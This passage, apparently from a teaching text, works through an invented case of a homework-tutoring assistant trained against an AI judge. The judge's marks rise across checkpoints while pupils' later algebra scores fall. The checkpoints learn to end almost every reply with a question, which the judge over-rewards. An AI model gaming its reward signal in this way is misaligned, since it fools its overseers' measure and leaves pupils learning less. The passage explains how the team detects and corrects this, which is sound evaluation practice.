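The homework team saves a checkpoint of Version B before training and four more during training. The team randomly assigns 400 pupils to each of the five checkpoints, and after six weeks all 2,000 take an algebra test without the assistant. These figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | Judge's average mark (0 to 4) | Replies ending in a question | Later test (out of 100) | Correlation of mark and test over the latest three checkpoints |
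|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 3.0 | 60 per cent | 61.0 | – |
| 1 | 3.3 | 66 per cent | 63.5 | – |
| 2 | 3.5 | 79 per cent | 64.2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 91 per cent | 62.9 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 98 per cent | 60.4 | −0.98 |

A correlation over three points is crude, but the change of sign is also clear in the test scores. The judge's marks were a good guide up to checkpoint 2 and a bad one afterwards, so the correlation of 0.07 over all five checkpoints doesn't mean they were worthless throughout.

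If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average score of 400 pupils has a standard error of 0.75, and the margin of error for a difference between two checkpoints is about ±2.1 points. The team's rule, written before training, was to release the earliest checkpoint that is within this margin of the best one and clearly beats the untrained version. Checkpoint 2 has the highest test score, but the team releases checkpoint 1, which is 0.7 points behind it and 2.5 points ahead of the untrained version. Pupils may learn slightly less with checkpoint 1, but its replies are closer to those on which the teachers first tested the judge. If the team had used the judge's marks alone, it would have released checkpoint 4, whose pupils did no better than those with the untrained version.

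The top checkpoint's test score slightly overstates how well it teaches. If all five checkpoints taught equally well, luck alone would put the best of them about 0.9 points above the average. Before the team tells schools about a gain of 2.5 points, it should compare checkpoint 1 with the untrained version on new pupils and a new test.

The teachers also mark a sample of replies without knowing which checkpoint they came from. They give checkpoint 1 an average of 3.3, as the judge did, but checkpoint 4 only 3.1. The judge had been giving almost any closing question the points meant for a manageable next step. The team changes the judge's instructions so that a question counts only if the reply has given the pupil what she needs to answer it. It then marks the saved replies again and resumes training from checkpoint 1.

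Neither the later test nor the judge's marks take into account how long pupils spend on a problem. According to the team's logs, pupils spent ten minutes on a typical problem with the untrained version and eleven with checkpoint 1. The father who complained about his daughter's evenings would want to know about the extra minute.
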